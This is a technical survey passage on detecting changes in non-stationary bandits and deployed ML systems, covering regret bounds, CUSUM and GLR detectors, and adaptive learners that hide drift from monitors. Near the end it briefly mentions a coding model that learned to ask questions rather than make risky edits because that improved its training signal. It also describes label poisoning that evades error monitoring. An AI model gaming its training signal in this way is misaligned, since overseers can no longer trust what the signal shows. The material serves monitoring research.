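The first term is the regret from exploration and the second is the regret from delay. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at a = 3/√n. A share of 2% is best if an option improves every 22,500 requests, a little over two days. If an improvement comes only once in a million requests, the best share is 0.3%, and the regret is about 2,400 failures, half from exploration and half from delay. At 2%, the regret would be about 8,200 failures.

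### Why low regret in quiet times makes a learner slow

The minimum of that sum grows like √n. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that no schedule can avoid this growth. They compare a world that never changes, in which one idle option is always inferior, with a world in which that option becomes the best for a single stretch of time and then reverts.

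1. A learner with low regret in the quiet world rarely tries the idle option, because each try costs the difference between the two options.
2. Divide the horizon into stretches of equal length. At least one of them contains no more than the average number of tries.
3. If the option improves during that stretch, only those tries can reveal it. The evidence available is the number of tries times a KL divergence, here that of the old distribution from the new one.
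4. If that evidence is about one unit or less, the learner behaves much as it would have if nothing had changed, and so it spends a good part of the stretch on the old option.
5. Each request it sends there costs the difference between the improved option and the old one. The rarer the tries, the longer such a stretch can be.

The regret when nothing changes, multiplied by the regret when a change occurs, is therefore at least a constant times n. The constant depends on the differences between the options and on the KL divergence.

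Suppose the service tries an idle option 1,000 times in a million requests, which causes 100 extra failures. A stretch of 5,800 requests then contains about six tries on average, and each provides 0.154 units of evidence. For at least one such stretch, if the option's failure rate improved to 0.1, the service would have at least 190 extra failures on average. Halving the number of tries halves the first figure and doubles the second. Whatever the service does, one of the two figures is at least about 140, and this minimum grows like the square root of the number of requests.

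Learners that do best when nothing changes can have the worst regret after a change. Over a horizon of n steps, the upper confidence bound (UCB) method tries an inferior option only about log n times, so its regret after a change can be of order n/log n, nearly proportional to the horizon. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, UCB switched quickly when an option improved at step 3,000, because its estimate of that option was still uncertain. When the option worsened again at step 5,000, UCB took a very long time to return to its earlier choice.

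The argument requires an idle option to improve while the option in use stays the same. If every option changes at the same moment, the option in use reveals the change. If options can only get worse, there is no improvement to miss. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* that other researchers have proved logarithmic regret in both cases. A service could do without forced exploration if its error rates changed only because users sent harder requests to all options alike, but it needs exploration to find out that a provider it isn't using has improved its model without announcing it.

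### CUSUM-UCB step by step

Hartland and colleagues put a Page-Hinkley test inside a bandit algorithm in 2006, but they did not bound its regret. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2018), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, set out to prove such a bound for an algorithm called CUSUM-UCB. It works like this:

1. **Estimate.** At the start, choose each option M times and record its average reward û.
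2. **Monitor.** For each later reward x from that option, add x − û − ε to one sum and û − x − ε to another, both with a floor at zero. The two sums catch rises and falls.
3. **Choose.** With probability α, pick one of the K options at random. Otherwise pick the option with the highest value of its average reward plus √(log N/Nᵢ), where Nᵢ counts the option's rewards since its last restart and N is the total of these counts.
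4. **Restart.** If either sum reaches h, discard that option's record and estimate its mean again from M new rewards.

The analysis assumes rewards of 0 or 1, more than K · M steps between changes, and a known ε such that any mean that changes does so by at least 3ε. Of that 3ε, one ε allows for error in û, another covers the slack, and the third pushes the sum upward after a change.

For the service, a smallest change of 0.1 gives an ε of 0.033. The bound that Liu and colleagues use then requires an M of about 1,660 to keep the error in û below ε with 95% probability. The five initial estimates would take 8,300 requests, most of a day's traffic.

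Liu and colleagues bound how often the algorithm chooses an option that is not the best. Let F be the expected number of false alarms, D the expected delay and Δ the smallest difference between that option and the best one. The expected number of such choices is at most

(C + F) · (4 log n/Δ² + 3.3) + C · D + αn/K + 3.3.

In this expression, C · D is the loss from delay, αn/K is the loss from exploration, and the first product is the loss from relearning, which follows false alarms as well as real changes. With a million requests and a difference of 0.1, relearning takes up to about 5,500 tries per restart, or 550 extra failures. That is up to three times what the service loses during a delay of 1,800 requests.

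A detector requires on the order of log(n/C) observations to raise an alarm, and forced exploration supplies one for each option every K/α steps, so the detection delay is inversely proportional to α. The regret from exploration and the regret from delay balance when α is of order √(C · log(n/C)/n), which gives a total regret of order √(nC · log(n/C)). Setting α and h this way requires knowing the horizon n and the number of changes C in advance.

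Besson and colleagues found mistakes in the proof of this guarantee, which applies Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for a fixed number of observations, even though both that number and the threshold are random. The constants are also unusable. In simulations with ε = 0.1 and M = 100, the formula gives a threshold h of about 5 × 10⁵⁰, and the recommended exploration share stays above 100% until the horizon exceeds 10⁵⁰ steps. Liu and colleagues instead used thresholds of 20 and 50, tuned by simulation.

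With those settings, the algorithm worked well. Liu and colleagues modeled regret as growing with a power of time, where an exponent of 1 means that average regret per round does not shrink. On click data for five Yahoo news articles, the exponent was 0.69 for CUSUM-UCB and 0.79 for a version using the Page-Hinkley test, for which they could not prove a bound. They attribute the difference to frequent changes, which let the running average drift before the test raises an alarm. On simulated data with rarer changes, the Page-Hinkley version had a slightly lower exponent, 0.69 compared with 0.72.

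### What later algorithms no longer need to know

The algorithm of Besson and colleagues, GLR-klUCB, needs neither ε nor C. Its generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) detector estimates the means before and after a change from the data, so it needs no minimum size of change. For the exploration share, the algorithm uses

α₀ · √(kK · log n/n),

where k − 1 is the number of alarms so far. The count of alarms stands in for the unknown number of changes, so exploration increases with every restart. After an alarm on any option, the main version discards the records of all of them.

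The regret is of order √(CKn · log n)/d², where d is the size of the smallest change. The proof requires each stable stretch to last at least twice the detection delay. With five options, a million requests, a change of 0.2 and α₀ = 1, exploration takes 0.8% of requests, and each stretch must last more than 3 million requests, which is longer than the horizon. Ten times as much exploration reduces the required length to about 320,000 requests. Besson and colleagues report that the algorithm also performs well when the condition fails.

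Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, instead lower the exploration rate as time passes since the last alarm. The learner tries all K options in turn, waits, and tries them again, with a longer wait each time. When u steps have passed since the alarm, it explores on a share of about α/√u of its steps. They reason that after a long period without an alarm, the learner has already collected enough reward to offset the loss from a long delay in detecting the next change.

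The table applies this schedule to the service with α = 10, again with 36 observations per alarm.

| Requests before an idle option improves | Failures from exploration by then | Failures during the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 160 | about 190 |
| 100,000 | about 510 | about 580 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,600 | about 1,810 |

The diminishing schedule keeps the two losses close whenever the change comes, without any information about how often to expect one. A fixed rate does this only at the frequency of change the operator tuned it for. With one improvement in a million requests, the tuned rate results in 2,400 failures and the diminishing schedule in about 3,400.

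Li and colleagues prove that the schedule achieves near-optimal regret with the GLR detector and with M-UCB's simpler detector, which compares the two halves of a window. Both results require each stretch between changes to be long compared with the square root of the previous stretch's length, and the simpler detector also requires a known lower limit on the size of a change. Li and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that exploring less helped when changes were too frequent for any detector. Algorithms given the number of changes explored heavily and still missed many of them, whereas the diminishing schedule left more requests for UCB, which adapted gradually by itself.

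Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) give a more general result in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*. They combine any suitable bandit algorithm with any suitable detector and bound the regret by the sum of five terms, which cover false alarms, late detections, ordinary learning within each stretch between changes, delay and exploration. They keep the terms separate by hiding the forced tries from the bandit algorithm, so its known regret bound applies unchanged. The detector may still use all the data.

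| Algorithm | Size of a change | Time between changes | Horizon | Number of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM-UCB | at least 3ε, with ε known | more than K · M steps | known | known |
| GLR-klUCB | may be unknown | at least twice the delay, which grows like √(n log n) | known | may be unknown |
| Diminishing exploration with the M-UCB detector | known lower limit | long compared with the root of the previous stretch | known, for the thresholds | may be unknown |
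| Diminishing exploration with GLR | may be unknown | at least twice the delay, which grows like the root of the stretch | known, for the threshold | may be unknown |
| Modular combination | may be unknown | of order √(n log n) | known | may be unknown |

An unknown horizon is the easiest of these gaps to fill. The learner can assume a short horizon and restart with one twice as long each time it runs out. No similar method removes the condition on the time between changes. The proofs need that condition because they treat a missed change as reducing reward for the rest of the horizon. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, with changes at least 1,000 steps apart on average, the algorithms missed only two or three changes in a row before detecting one, so the loss was much smaller than the proofs assume.

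The evidence that forced exploration helps in practice is weaker than the theory suggests. Over ten million steps, Huang and colleagues measured an average regret of 20,729 with it and 22,260 without it. With only 20 runs of each and standard deviations of 3,531 and 6,533, the difference could easily be due to chance. Forced exploration should help less when the option in use often changes along with the idle ones, because the monitor can then detect the change from the option already in use.

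### A regret bound that begins to apply after 400 trillion steps

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, an algorithm with a much wider guarantee. MASTER needs no information about the size, number or spacing of changes. Its guarantee covers gradual as well as sudden changes, and applies to several kinds of reinforcement learning besides bandits. The algorithm achieves the best possible order of regret, up to logarithmic factors.

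MASTER runs many copies of a learning algorithm designed for a stationary environment, some for short periods and some for long ones, on a random schedule. When periods overlap, the copy with the shortest period makes the choices. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. An *improvement test* restarts everything if a copy's average reward is far above the lowest of these estimates, and a *deterioration test* does so if the average reward is far below them.

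Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out how far apart the averages have to be. The difference must reach at least

c · (log₂ n + 1) · log n/√n,

with c = 54 for the improvement test and c = 18 for the deterioration test. At a horizon of one million steps, these thresholds are 15.6 and 5.2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two averages can never differ by more than 1, and neither test can raise an alarm.

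Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum horizon for detection at 1.24 billion steps, but their inequality gives this figure only for the improvement test. The deterioration test has a threshold one third as high, so by the same inequality it could raise an alarm from about 80 million steps. Both figures assume the most favorable circumstances. With the settings Wei and Luo proposed for bandits, the minimum is 143 billion steps even for two options. At 10,000 requests a day, 80 million steps take 22 years and 143 billion take 39,000 years.

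The regret bound has the same problem. A learner can lose at most 1 per step, so a bound on its regret over n steps is informative only if it is below n. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, MASTER's bound exceeds n for every n up to 4 × 10¹⁴.

They also ran MASTER on bandits with five options for up to 100,000 steps. It never declared a change in any setting, as the arithmetic guarantees, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarts at random on 5% of steps. In later simulations by Huang and colleagues, with about ten changes in 100,000 steps, MASTER's average regret was 13,289, compared with 7,563 for UCB with no detector. Li and colleagues, a separate group, also found that MASTER had higher regret than their own algorithm.

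These results show that MASTER is impractical as published, not that its design is bad. Huang and colleagues found the threshold from the proof too conservative for their own GLR detector and lowered it, but they ran MASTER with its original settings. CUSUM-UCB would perform even worse than MASTER if run with the constants from its proof. Lower thresholds might make MASTER useful too, though the existing proof would no longer apply.

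### How much a better detector can reduce regret

CUSUM's exact theorem concerns the expected delay at a given ARL, but a regret proof needs bounds on the probabilities of a false alarm and a late detection. Huang and colleagues require each probability to be below about 1/n, because a single false alarm or late detection may count as a loss over the whole horizon. With an ARL of n, the probability of a false alarm within n observations is about 63%. Reducing it to 1/n requires an ARL of roughly n², which doubles the threshold log γ and, to first order, the delay. A short expected delay is not enough either, because there can still be a small chance of a very long one.

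Once a detector meets these requirements with on the order of log n observations, improving it further does not change the order of the regret. Suppose a better detector needed 18 observations instead of 36 to register that an idle option had improved. The service could then explore less, and the lowest achievable total for one improvement in a million requests would fall from 2,400 failures to 1,700. Halving the number of observations reduces this total by 29% because the total is proportional to the square root of that number. Relearning would cause as many failures as before.

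A learner can reach nearly the same order of regret without a detector. Garivier and Moulines analyzed a version of UCB that averages only the most recent rewards, in a window whose length depends on n and C. Its regret is of order √(Cn · log n), as good as the bounds for most algorithms with detectors. Detectors have an advantage in experiments. On the Yahoo data with five articles, the windowed version's regret grew in proportion to time, while CUSUM-UCB's regret grew like time to the power 0.69.

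In the worst case over all possible rewards, even perfect detection would not improve the order of the regret. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(KCn) that holds even for a learner who knows when every change occurs, because the options may differ so little that finding the best one again takes many trials. Detection becomes the main difficulty when the differences between options are large and fixed. A learner who knew the change times could then keep the regret to order KC · log(n/C). Huang and colleagues suspect that no learner can do this without knowing the change times, and Garivier and Moulines's argument supports them.

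The choice of bandit algorithm can matter more than the choice of detector. The table gives the average regret in simulations by Huang and colleagues with about ten changes in 100,000 steps. The klUCB algorithm is a variant of UCB that uses the KL divergence to estimate more precisely how good an option might still be.

| Detector | Bandit algorithm | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | UCB | 7,563 |
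| CUSUM | klUCB | 4,455 |
| Generalized Shiryaev-Roberts | klUCB | 1,154 |
| GLR | klUCB | 972 |
| GLR | UCB | 2,030 |

Replacing GLR with a generalized Shiryaev-Roberts detector raises the regret by 19%, while replacing klUCB with UCB more than doubles it. On average, GLR with UCB detected 8.5 of 9.6 changes and GLR with klUCB detected 7.7, but GLR with UCB lost more reward. CUSUM, the only detector in the table with an exact optimality theorem, has the highest regret of the three detectors. The theorem assumes known distributions, whereas this CUSUM estimates each mean from a limited sample and uses a slack that the operator must choose in advance, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

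## Changes that fade, including those the learner itself hides

CUSUM's exact optimality theorem assumes a single, abrupt, lasting change, and most regret bounds for bandits also require each new state to last. In practice, a change can develop gradually or end before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. In an adaptive system, the learner may end the change by correcting its own errors.

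### Gradual, temporary and repeated changes

*Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) defines a gradual change as one in which the mean is constant until the change point and then changes continuously. Suppose the service's error rate climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 over a day. The likelihood-ratio scores for a rise to 0.3 are negative on average while the rate is below 0.248, so the CUSUM sum still tends to fall for almost half the day. CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm, but the exact theorem no longer rules out a faster detector.

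The closest optimality result is for changes that arrive in stages. After a power line fails, for example, the network passes through several temporary phases before settling into a new state. Xie and colleagues describe two versions of CUSUM for this problem that also search over the unknown phase lengths. Both are first-order optimal, though one requires extra conditions. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, ask instead whether a slowly moving mean has drifted from its earlier average by enough to matter in practice.

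After a temporary change, also called a transient or epidemic change, the data return to f0. Changes are repeated when temporary changes recur or one lasting change follows another. Monitors usually handle a series of lasting changes by restarting after each alarm. The exact theorem then applies again, provided the new starting distribution is known and the next change comes after the restart.

If the 30-point CUSUM restarts during a fault and keeps the old baseline of 0.2, it raises another alarm about every 118 requests until the fault ends. It doesn't signal the end of the fault, so the service needs a second CUSUM for that, with scores for a fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

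### Faults that end before the alarm

The 30-point CUSUM has an average delay of 118 requests. The table shows how often it raises an alarm during a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 that ends by itself, if its sum is zero when the rise begins. The first two rows are exact, and the others come from a continuous approximation.

| Length of the fault | Extra failures | Chance of an alarm during the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
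| 9 requests | 0.9 | 0 |
| 30 requests | 3 | 2.5% |
| 60 requests | 6 | about 20% |
| 118 requests | 12 | about 60% |

A fault half as long as the average delay therefore goes undetected about four times in five. The shortest faults always go undetected, because nine failures in a row add only 27 points, too few to trigger an alarm.

Average delay is a poor measure for temporary faults, since an alarm raised after the fault has ended may be worthless. In satellite navigation, a receiver must warn its user within a prescribed time when its position becomes unreliable, and a later warning counts as a miss. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, therefore minimize the probability of a miss under a limit on false alarms. Their detector adds up the evidence from only the last m observations.

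They prove two simple bounds for this moving sum. The chance of missing a change that lasts m observations is at most the chance that the sum over m observations from f1 falls below the threshold. The probability of a false alarm within n observations is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that the sum over m observations from f0 reaches the threshold.

Suppose the requirement is at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 requests and at least a 90% chance of catching a rise to 0.3. By these bounds, the fault has to last about 670 requests, or more than an hour and a half at 10,000 requests a day. The false-alarm bound is conservative because it treats overlapping windows as independent. The 72-point CUSUM meets the same false-alarm limit and takes 327 requests on average to catch the rise.

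A moving sum also needs a window roughly as long as the change it is meant to detect. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the method seems sensitive to a mismatch between the two.

*Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues, 2021) proves an exact result for changes that are equally likely to end at every step. A CUSUM that subtracts the right constant from the evidence at each step has the highest worst-case probability of detecting such a change before it ends. The constant is larger when changes are shorter. If the service's faults last 60 requests on average, it is 0.0168 per request, more than half of the 0.0282 of evidence that each request provides during a fault. If faults average fewer than about 36 requests, the sum tends to fall even during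 a fault, and an alarm requires an unlucky run of failures.

In simulations with a shift of two standard deviations that lasted ten observations on average, the modified CUSUM detected 61% of changes and the moving sum detected 50%. The moving sum did better when every change had the same length and its window matched that length. Tartakovsky and colleagues described finding the best detector for changes of a fixed length greater than one observation as an open problem.

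### Maximizing the chance of an alarm in time

*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) solves one version of that problem. An alarm succeeds if it comes within the first ξ observations of a change, and all alarms in that window count equally. The data may return to f0 after the window, and further episodes may follow.

If the window ξ is 1, the best rule is the Shewhart chart, which uses only the latest observation. For longer windows, the best rule adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible start within the last ξ observations. This sum is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic without the terms for changes that are too old to detect in time. The threshold varies with the recent data because strong evidence from the latest observation will still count at the next step, which makes waiting more valuable.

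The rule is exactly optimal for the average probability of success, averaged over the times when a change might occur while the monitor is still running. If the monitor restarts after every alarm, this average is its chance of catching a change that comes at a random moment. For windows longer than one observation, Tajer and Heydari do not claim exact optimality for the worst time of change.

They compared the detectors on a Gaussian mean that rises by one standard deviation, with a window of two observations. At an ARL of about 100, the lowest success probability across several change times was 0.192 for the new rule, 0.176 for the Shewhart chart and 0.099 for CUSUM. At an ARL of about 20, all three were between 0.43 and 0.46. CUSUM does worse than the others at the higher ARL because its threshold is then hard to reach in two observations.

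Longer windows make the exact rule impractical. For a window of 60 requests, the service's threshold would depend on the last 59 outcomes, which have more than 10^17 possible combinations. In the limit of large γ, a constant threshold is enough if the window is longer than log γ / KL by a fixed percentage, and the worst-case chance of success then tends to 1. With γ set to the ARL of the 30-point CUSUM, log γ / KL is 280 requests, so the result offers little help with faults that last 30 or 60 requests.

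### The learner wins the race

A lasting change in the environment can look temporary to the monitor if the learner adapts to it. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an adaptive random forest. The forest is a group of ten decision trees that vote on each prediction and keep learning from new examples. Each tree has an internal drift detector. When it detects a change, the forest replaces the tree with a newer one trained in the background. An external CUSUM or Page-Hinkley test tracks the errors of the whole forest.

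The internal detectors use ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which keeps a window of recent data, splits it into an older and a newer part, and reports drift if their averages differ by more than chance would likely explain.

After a change, the forest's error rate jumps and then returns to normal as the trees learn. The external monitor has to reach its threshold before then. Minato and colleagues prove a limit on its chances for a CUSUM with a known normal error rate. Let Δ be the jump in the error rate, k the slack and L the number of observations until the errors return to normal. If the sum starts at zero and h exceeds (Δ − k)L, the probability that it reaches h during those L observations is at most

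L · exp(−2(h − (Δ − k)L)²/L).

The term (Δ − k)L is the expected evidence the monitor accumulates in that time, and the exponential accounts for random variation. A Page-Hinkley monitor with the default threshold of 50 and default slack of 0.005, a known mean, and no forgetting has at least a 95% chance of missing a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 if the learner repairs it within 210 requests.

The bound is loose for more sensitive monitors. For the 30-point CUSUM and a repair that takes 30 requests, it exceeds 1, although the true chance of an alarm is 2.5%. It also covers only the time before the repair is complete. CUSUM will still raise an alarm eventually, but that alarm is not evidence of the change.

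### How the forest removes the evidence

Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams from the moment of the change with parts of the forest switched off, to find out which part hides the change. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors relative to a completely frozen forest. The first replacement of a tree accounted for 0.71%, and later replacements for 0.56%.

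The first replacement nevertheless greatly reduced detection. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 0.33 in the error rate, CUSUM detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace any trees. It detected 18 when the forest could make one replacement, and none when the forest worked normally.

The two results are compatible because a frozen forest makes extra errors indefinitely. Over 4,000 steps, a jump of 0.33 in the error rate would cause 1,320 extra errors. Although 0.71% of that total is only about nine errors, nine can determine whether a sum reaches 50.

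### Large changes can be harder to detect than moderate ones

CUSUM always detects a lasting change faster when the jump in the error rate is larger. With the adaptive forest, detection improved with jump size up to a point, then worsened as jumps grew larger. At a threshold of 25, CUSUM detected no jumps below 0.11 and 92% of those near 0.33, but only 4% of those at 0.50.

The reason is that the forest adapts faster to larger changes. On average, the sum peaked at about 5 for a jump of 0.03, about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, and 19 for a jump of 0.50. The average peak was below 50 at every size, so with a threshold of 50, CUSUM detected fewer than 1% of changes. With a threshold of 8, it reliably detected jumps above 0.15, but a threshold that low causes many false alarms once the learner makes errors in normal operation.

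At a threshold of 25, many alarms came only after the forest had replaced its first tree. The change was real, but these alarms came too late for an operator to influence the forest's first response to it.

Minato and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the effect because popular test streams contain jumps of at most 0.21, which are too small to show it at this threshold. They tested several combinations of learner and monitor on simulated financial series, where the learner made no errors before the change. The next table shows how many of 1,080 changes each combination detected. The plain tree and the non-adaptive forest have no internal drift detectors.

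| Learner | Monitor | Changes detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain tree | Page-Hinkley | 932 |
| Adaptive forest | Page-Hinkley | 0 |
| Non-adaptive forest | Page-Hinkley | 913 |
| Adaptive forest | ADWIN | 1,063 |
| Non-adaptive forest | ADWIN | 959 |

The Page-Hinkley test also missed all 1,080 changes with a second kind of adaptive ensemble, so the problem is not limited to one algorithm. EDDM, another detector that accumulates evidence, found 882 changes with the plain tree and none with the adaptive forest.

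### False alarms that the learner causes

The opposite problem occurs when the learner makes errors even in normal conditions. Random runs of errors then set off the internal detectors, and the forest replaces trees that were still good. In the simulations with checks at every step, this happened about once every 170 steps. Each new tree makes more errors at first because it has had little training, so the external monitor can report a change in the environment when there was none.

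On a stream of insect-sensor data with a single transition, the Page-Hinkley test raised 7 alarms with the plain tree and 86 with the adaptive forest. At most one of the 86 could be correct. The normal error rate on these streams was between 0.16 and 0.26, a range that includes the running example's rate of 0.2. A service with a similar learner might therefore have more trouble with false alarms than with hidden changes.

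With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer such false alarms but misses more real changes. Even when Minato and colleagues set the threshold to allow a single false alarm, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was at best 0.33.

### What it costs to keep the evidence visible

One remedy is to set the monitor's threshold low enough to raise an alarm before the learner recovers. An operator can simulate changes of different sizes, record how high the sum climbs before the learner recovers, and set the threshold just below that. Minato and colleagues did this for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40 and found that a threshold of about 22 also kept false alarms within their limit. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold both detected the change in time and met that limit. The running example's jump of 0.1 is too small by this standard, though the 0.12 cutoff depends on their forest and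 their limit on false alarms.

The operator can also make the learner adapt more slowly. When the forest's internal detectors checked for drift only at every 32nd step, the Page-Hinkley test again found many of the changes in the financial series. The drawback is that the forest keeps outdated trees for longer.

A windowed detector such as ADWIN compares recent data with slightly older data, so it can react to a short burst of errors if it checks often enough. In River, the library the team used, an external ADWIN checks every 32 steps by default. When the forest's internal detectors checked at every step and the external ADWIN still checked every 32, it missed more than half of the jumps above 0.35. When both checked at every step, the external ADWIN missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 0.30.

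Windowed detectors have their own weakness on noisy data. KSWIN, which compares the whole distribution of values in two windows, found every change in the financial series. But on streams with errors before the change, it raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand steps and detected 71% of changes, while CUSUM detected 93% and ADWIN 89%.

The third remedy is to use a learner that doesn't adapt. With the non-adaptive forest, the errors persisted and the Page-Hinkley test detected all of the larger jumps. But after a jump of 0.50, that forest was only about 74.5% accurate, around 24 percentage points below the adaptive forest.

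A service could avoid most of this loss by letting the adaptive learner make the decisions and running a frozen copy only for monitoring. This would take extra computation and require outcomes that can be used to score both models. For a classifier, the correct label shows whether each model was right. But the service with five options learns nothing about the frozen copy's choice when it differs from the learner's. It would have to send some requests to the option the copy chooses, which reduces reward, as forced exploration does.

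Minato and colleagues also propose, but have not tested, having the forest wait for the external monitor before it adapts. Delaying only tree replacement would not be enough, because the existing trees absorb most of the evidence through ordinary learning.

### How far the results reach

The evidence for hidden changes comes mainly from simulated streams, and all the experiments used tree-based learners in a single version of River. Neural networks adapt by a different process and may do so faster or slower. The six real streams mostly showed false alarms, or changes too small for any monitor to detect. They are also fixed recordings, which ruled out testing whether the differences between learners were statistically significant.

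The experiments also assume that the correct label arrives before the next prediction, but in medicine or credit scoring it may take months. If the learner and the monitor both depend on the same labels, the delay may slow both without changing which one responds to the change first. A learner that adapts without labels would have an advantage over a monitor that needs them.

The mechanism extends beyond the experiments, because a monitor that accumulates errors will miss a change whenever the learner corrects itself before enough errors build up. It is unclear how often this happens in deployed systems.

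### Whether a repaired change needs an alarm

Arguably, a change the learner has already repaired needs no alarm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) give some support to this view in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. They simulated clinical risk models and monitored calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks. After a small shift, continual retraining reduced the share of runs with an alarm to below 50%, often because it restored good calibration before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm. After a large shift, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations but did not prevent it.

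A missed alarm of the first kind does little harm if the operator only wants accurate predictions. In the experiments of Minato and colleagues, each extra error adds nearly one to the sum, so a change whose sum peaks at 33 has caused roughly 33 extra errors. That hardly matters for film recommendations, but in a system that approves payments or doses, the errors made during the repair may be the main damage.

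The reply also fails if the learner has adapted to something it should have resisted. Suppose an attacker feeds false labels to a fraud detector. As the detector learns them, its measured error rate returns to normal, even though the detector now lets the attacker's payments through. In a milder example, Cursor's coding model Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, a change that improved its training signal.

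Finally, other people may need to know about the change. If a provider's model deteriorates and the service's router moves traffic elsewhere, the service's own error rate recovers, so without an alarm the operator may never report the fault.

### When actions change the outcomes

A deployed system can also hide a change by altering the outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. If clinicians trust the model, they tend to give more follow-up care to patients with high predicted risks.

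Suppose 30% of a group of patients would return to the hospital without follow-up care, and the care prevents half of those returns. The hospital then records a 15% return rate, so a model that correctly predicted 30% appears to overestimate the risk. If the risk without follow-up care later rose to 40% while better care kept returns at 15%, the recorded outcomes would not change. The monitor has to estimate how many patients would have returned without the care, and it cannot do that from the recorded outcomes alone.

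Feng and colleagues monitor only the patients who received standard care, since the model's predictions did not alter their outcomes. This group contains too many low-risk patients, and the model's overall error rate in it can change merely because clinicians change whom they treat. They therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk. The comparison is valid if, among such patients, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment, or if the bias it introduces stays constant over time.

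Clinicians' trust in a model can delay a drift alarm. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few of these patients in the monitored group. Because the risk shifted most among them, detection took much longer. Greater trust made little difference when the shift was as large among low-risk patients.

The team also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using data from 2,434 patients at a San Francisco hospital. When the model was not updated, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and its statistic had begun to climb in May. The monitor raised no alarm for a version retrained every ten observations. This comparison is weak because the team began monitoring the retrained version only in October 2020, after the shift had probably started.

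A router can create the same problem without any clinicians. If it learns to send an option only easy requests, that option's recorded error rate falls, which can hide a decline in the underlying model. Forced exploration helps here too, because requests that the service assigns at random remain comparable over time. The clinical equivalent is to withhold the model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients, which Feng and colleagues mention as a possibility where it is ethical.

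## Raising an alarm only when a change does harm

Many changes do no harm. Suppose half of the service's requests are in English and half in Spanish, and the option in use fails on 20% of each. If Spanish grows to 90% of requests, a detector that compares inputs will raise an alarm, although the error rate is still 20%. Harmful changes can also be hard to detect. Suppose the provider alters its model, and the error rate doubles to 40% for a group of users who send 5% of the requests. The inputs don't change and the overall error rate rises only to 21%, but at 10,000 requests a day the group has 100 extra failures a day.

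A monitor can test for a change in the distribution, a fall in performance, or a *risk* (expected loss per request) above a stated limit. The growth in Spanish requests changes the distribution without lowering performance. The provider's change lowers performance slightly, and the operator would see risk above a limit of 0.25 only by measuring the group's risk separately.

### Testing for a rise in risk

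Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance that the operator chooses. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a loss with known bounds, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and a tolerance.
2. From labeled data collected before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk. It may be too low with probability at most δ_S.
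3. After each new outcome, compute a lower confidence bound on the average risk since deployment. The probability that this bound is *ever* too high must be at most δ_T.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T. The proof assumes independent observations and a bounded loss, but it allows the distribution to change in any way.

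Step 3 needs a *time-uniform* confidence bound, meaning one that holds at all times simultaneously with the stated probability. An ordinary bound is valid only at a single time fixed in advance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed an ordinary 90% bound as data arrived, the share of simulated streams in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. One way to build a time-uniform bound is to bet, for each candidate value m, that the risk is above m. If the risk is m, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/δ_T is at most δ_T, so the monitor can rule out every m for which the money grows that much.

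Suppose the option failed on 200 of 1,000 labeled requests before deployment, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, split equally between the two bounds. The upper bound on the original risk is about 0.226. With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm once the lower bound on the current risk exceeds 0.276. The table shows how long the alarm takes if the error rate is 0.3 from the first request. It assumes that the bets are tuned to a rate of 0.3, so a real monitor would take longer.

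| Labeled requests before deployment | Alarm line | Expected requests until the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.276 | about 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.258 | about 830 |
| none, with a fixed limit of 0.25 | 0.25 | about 580 |

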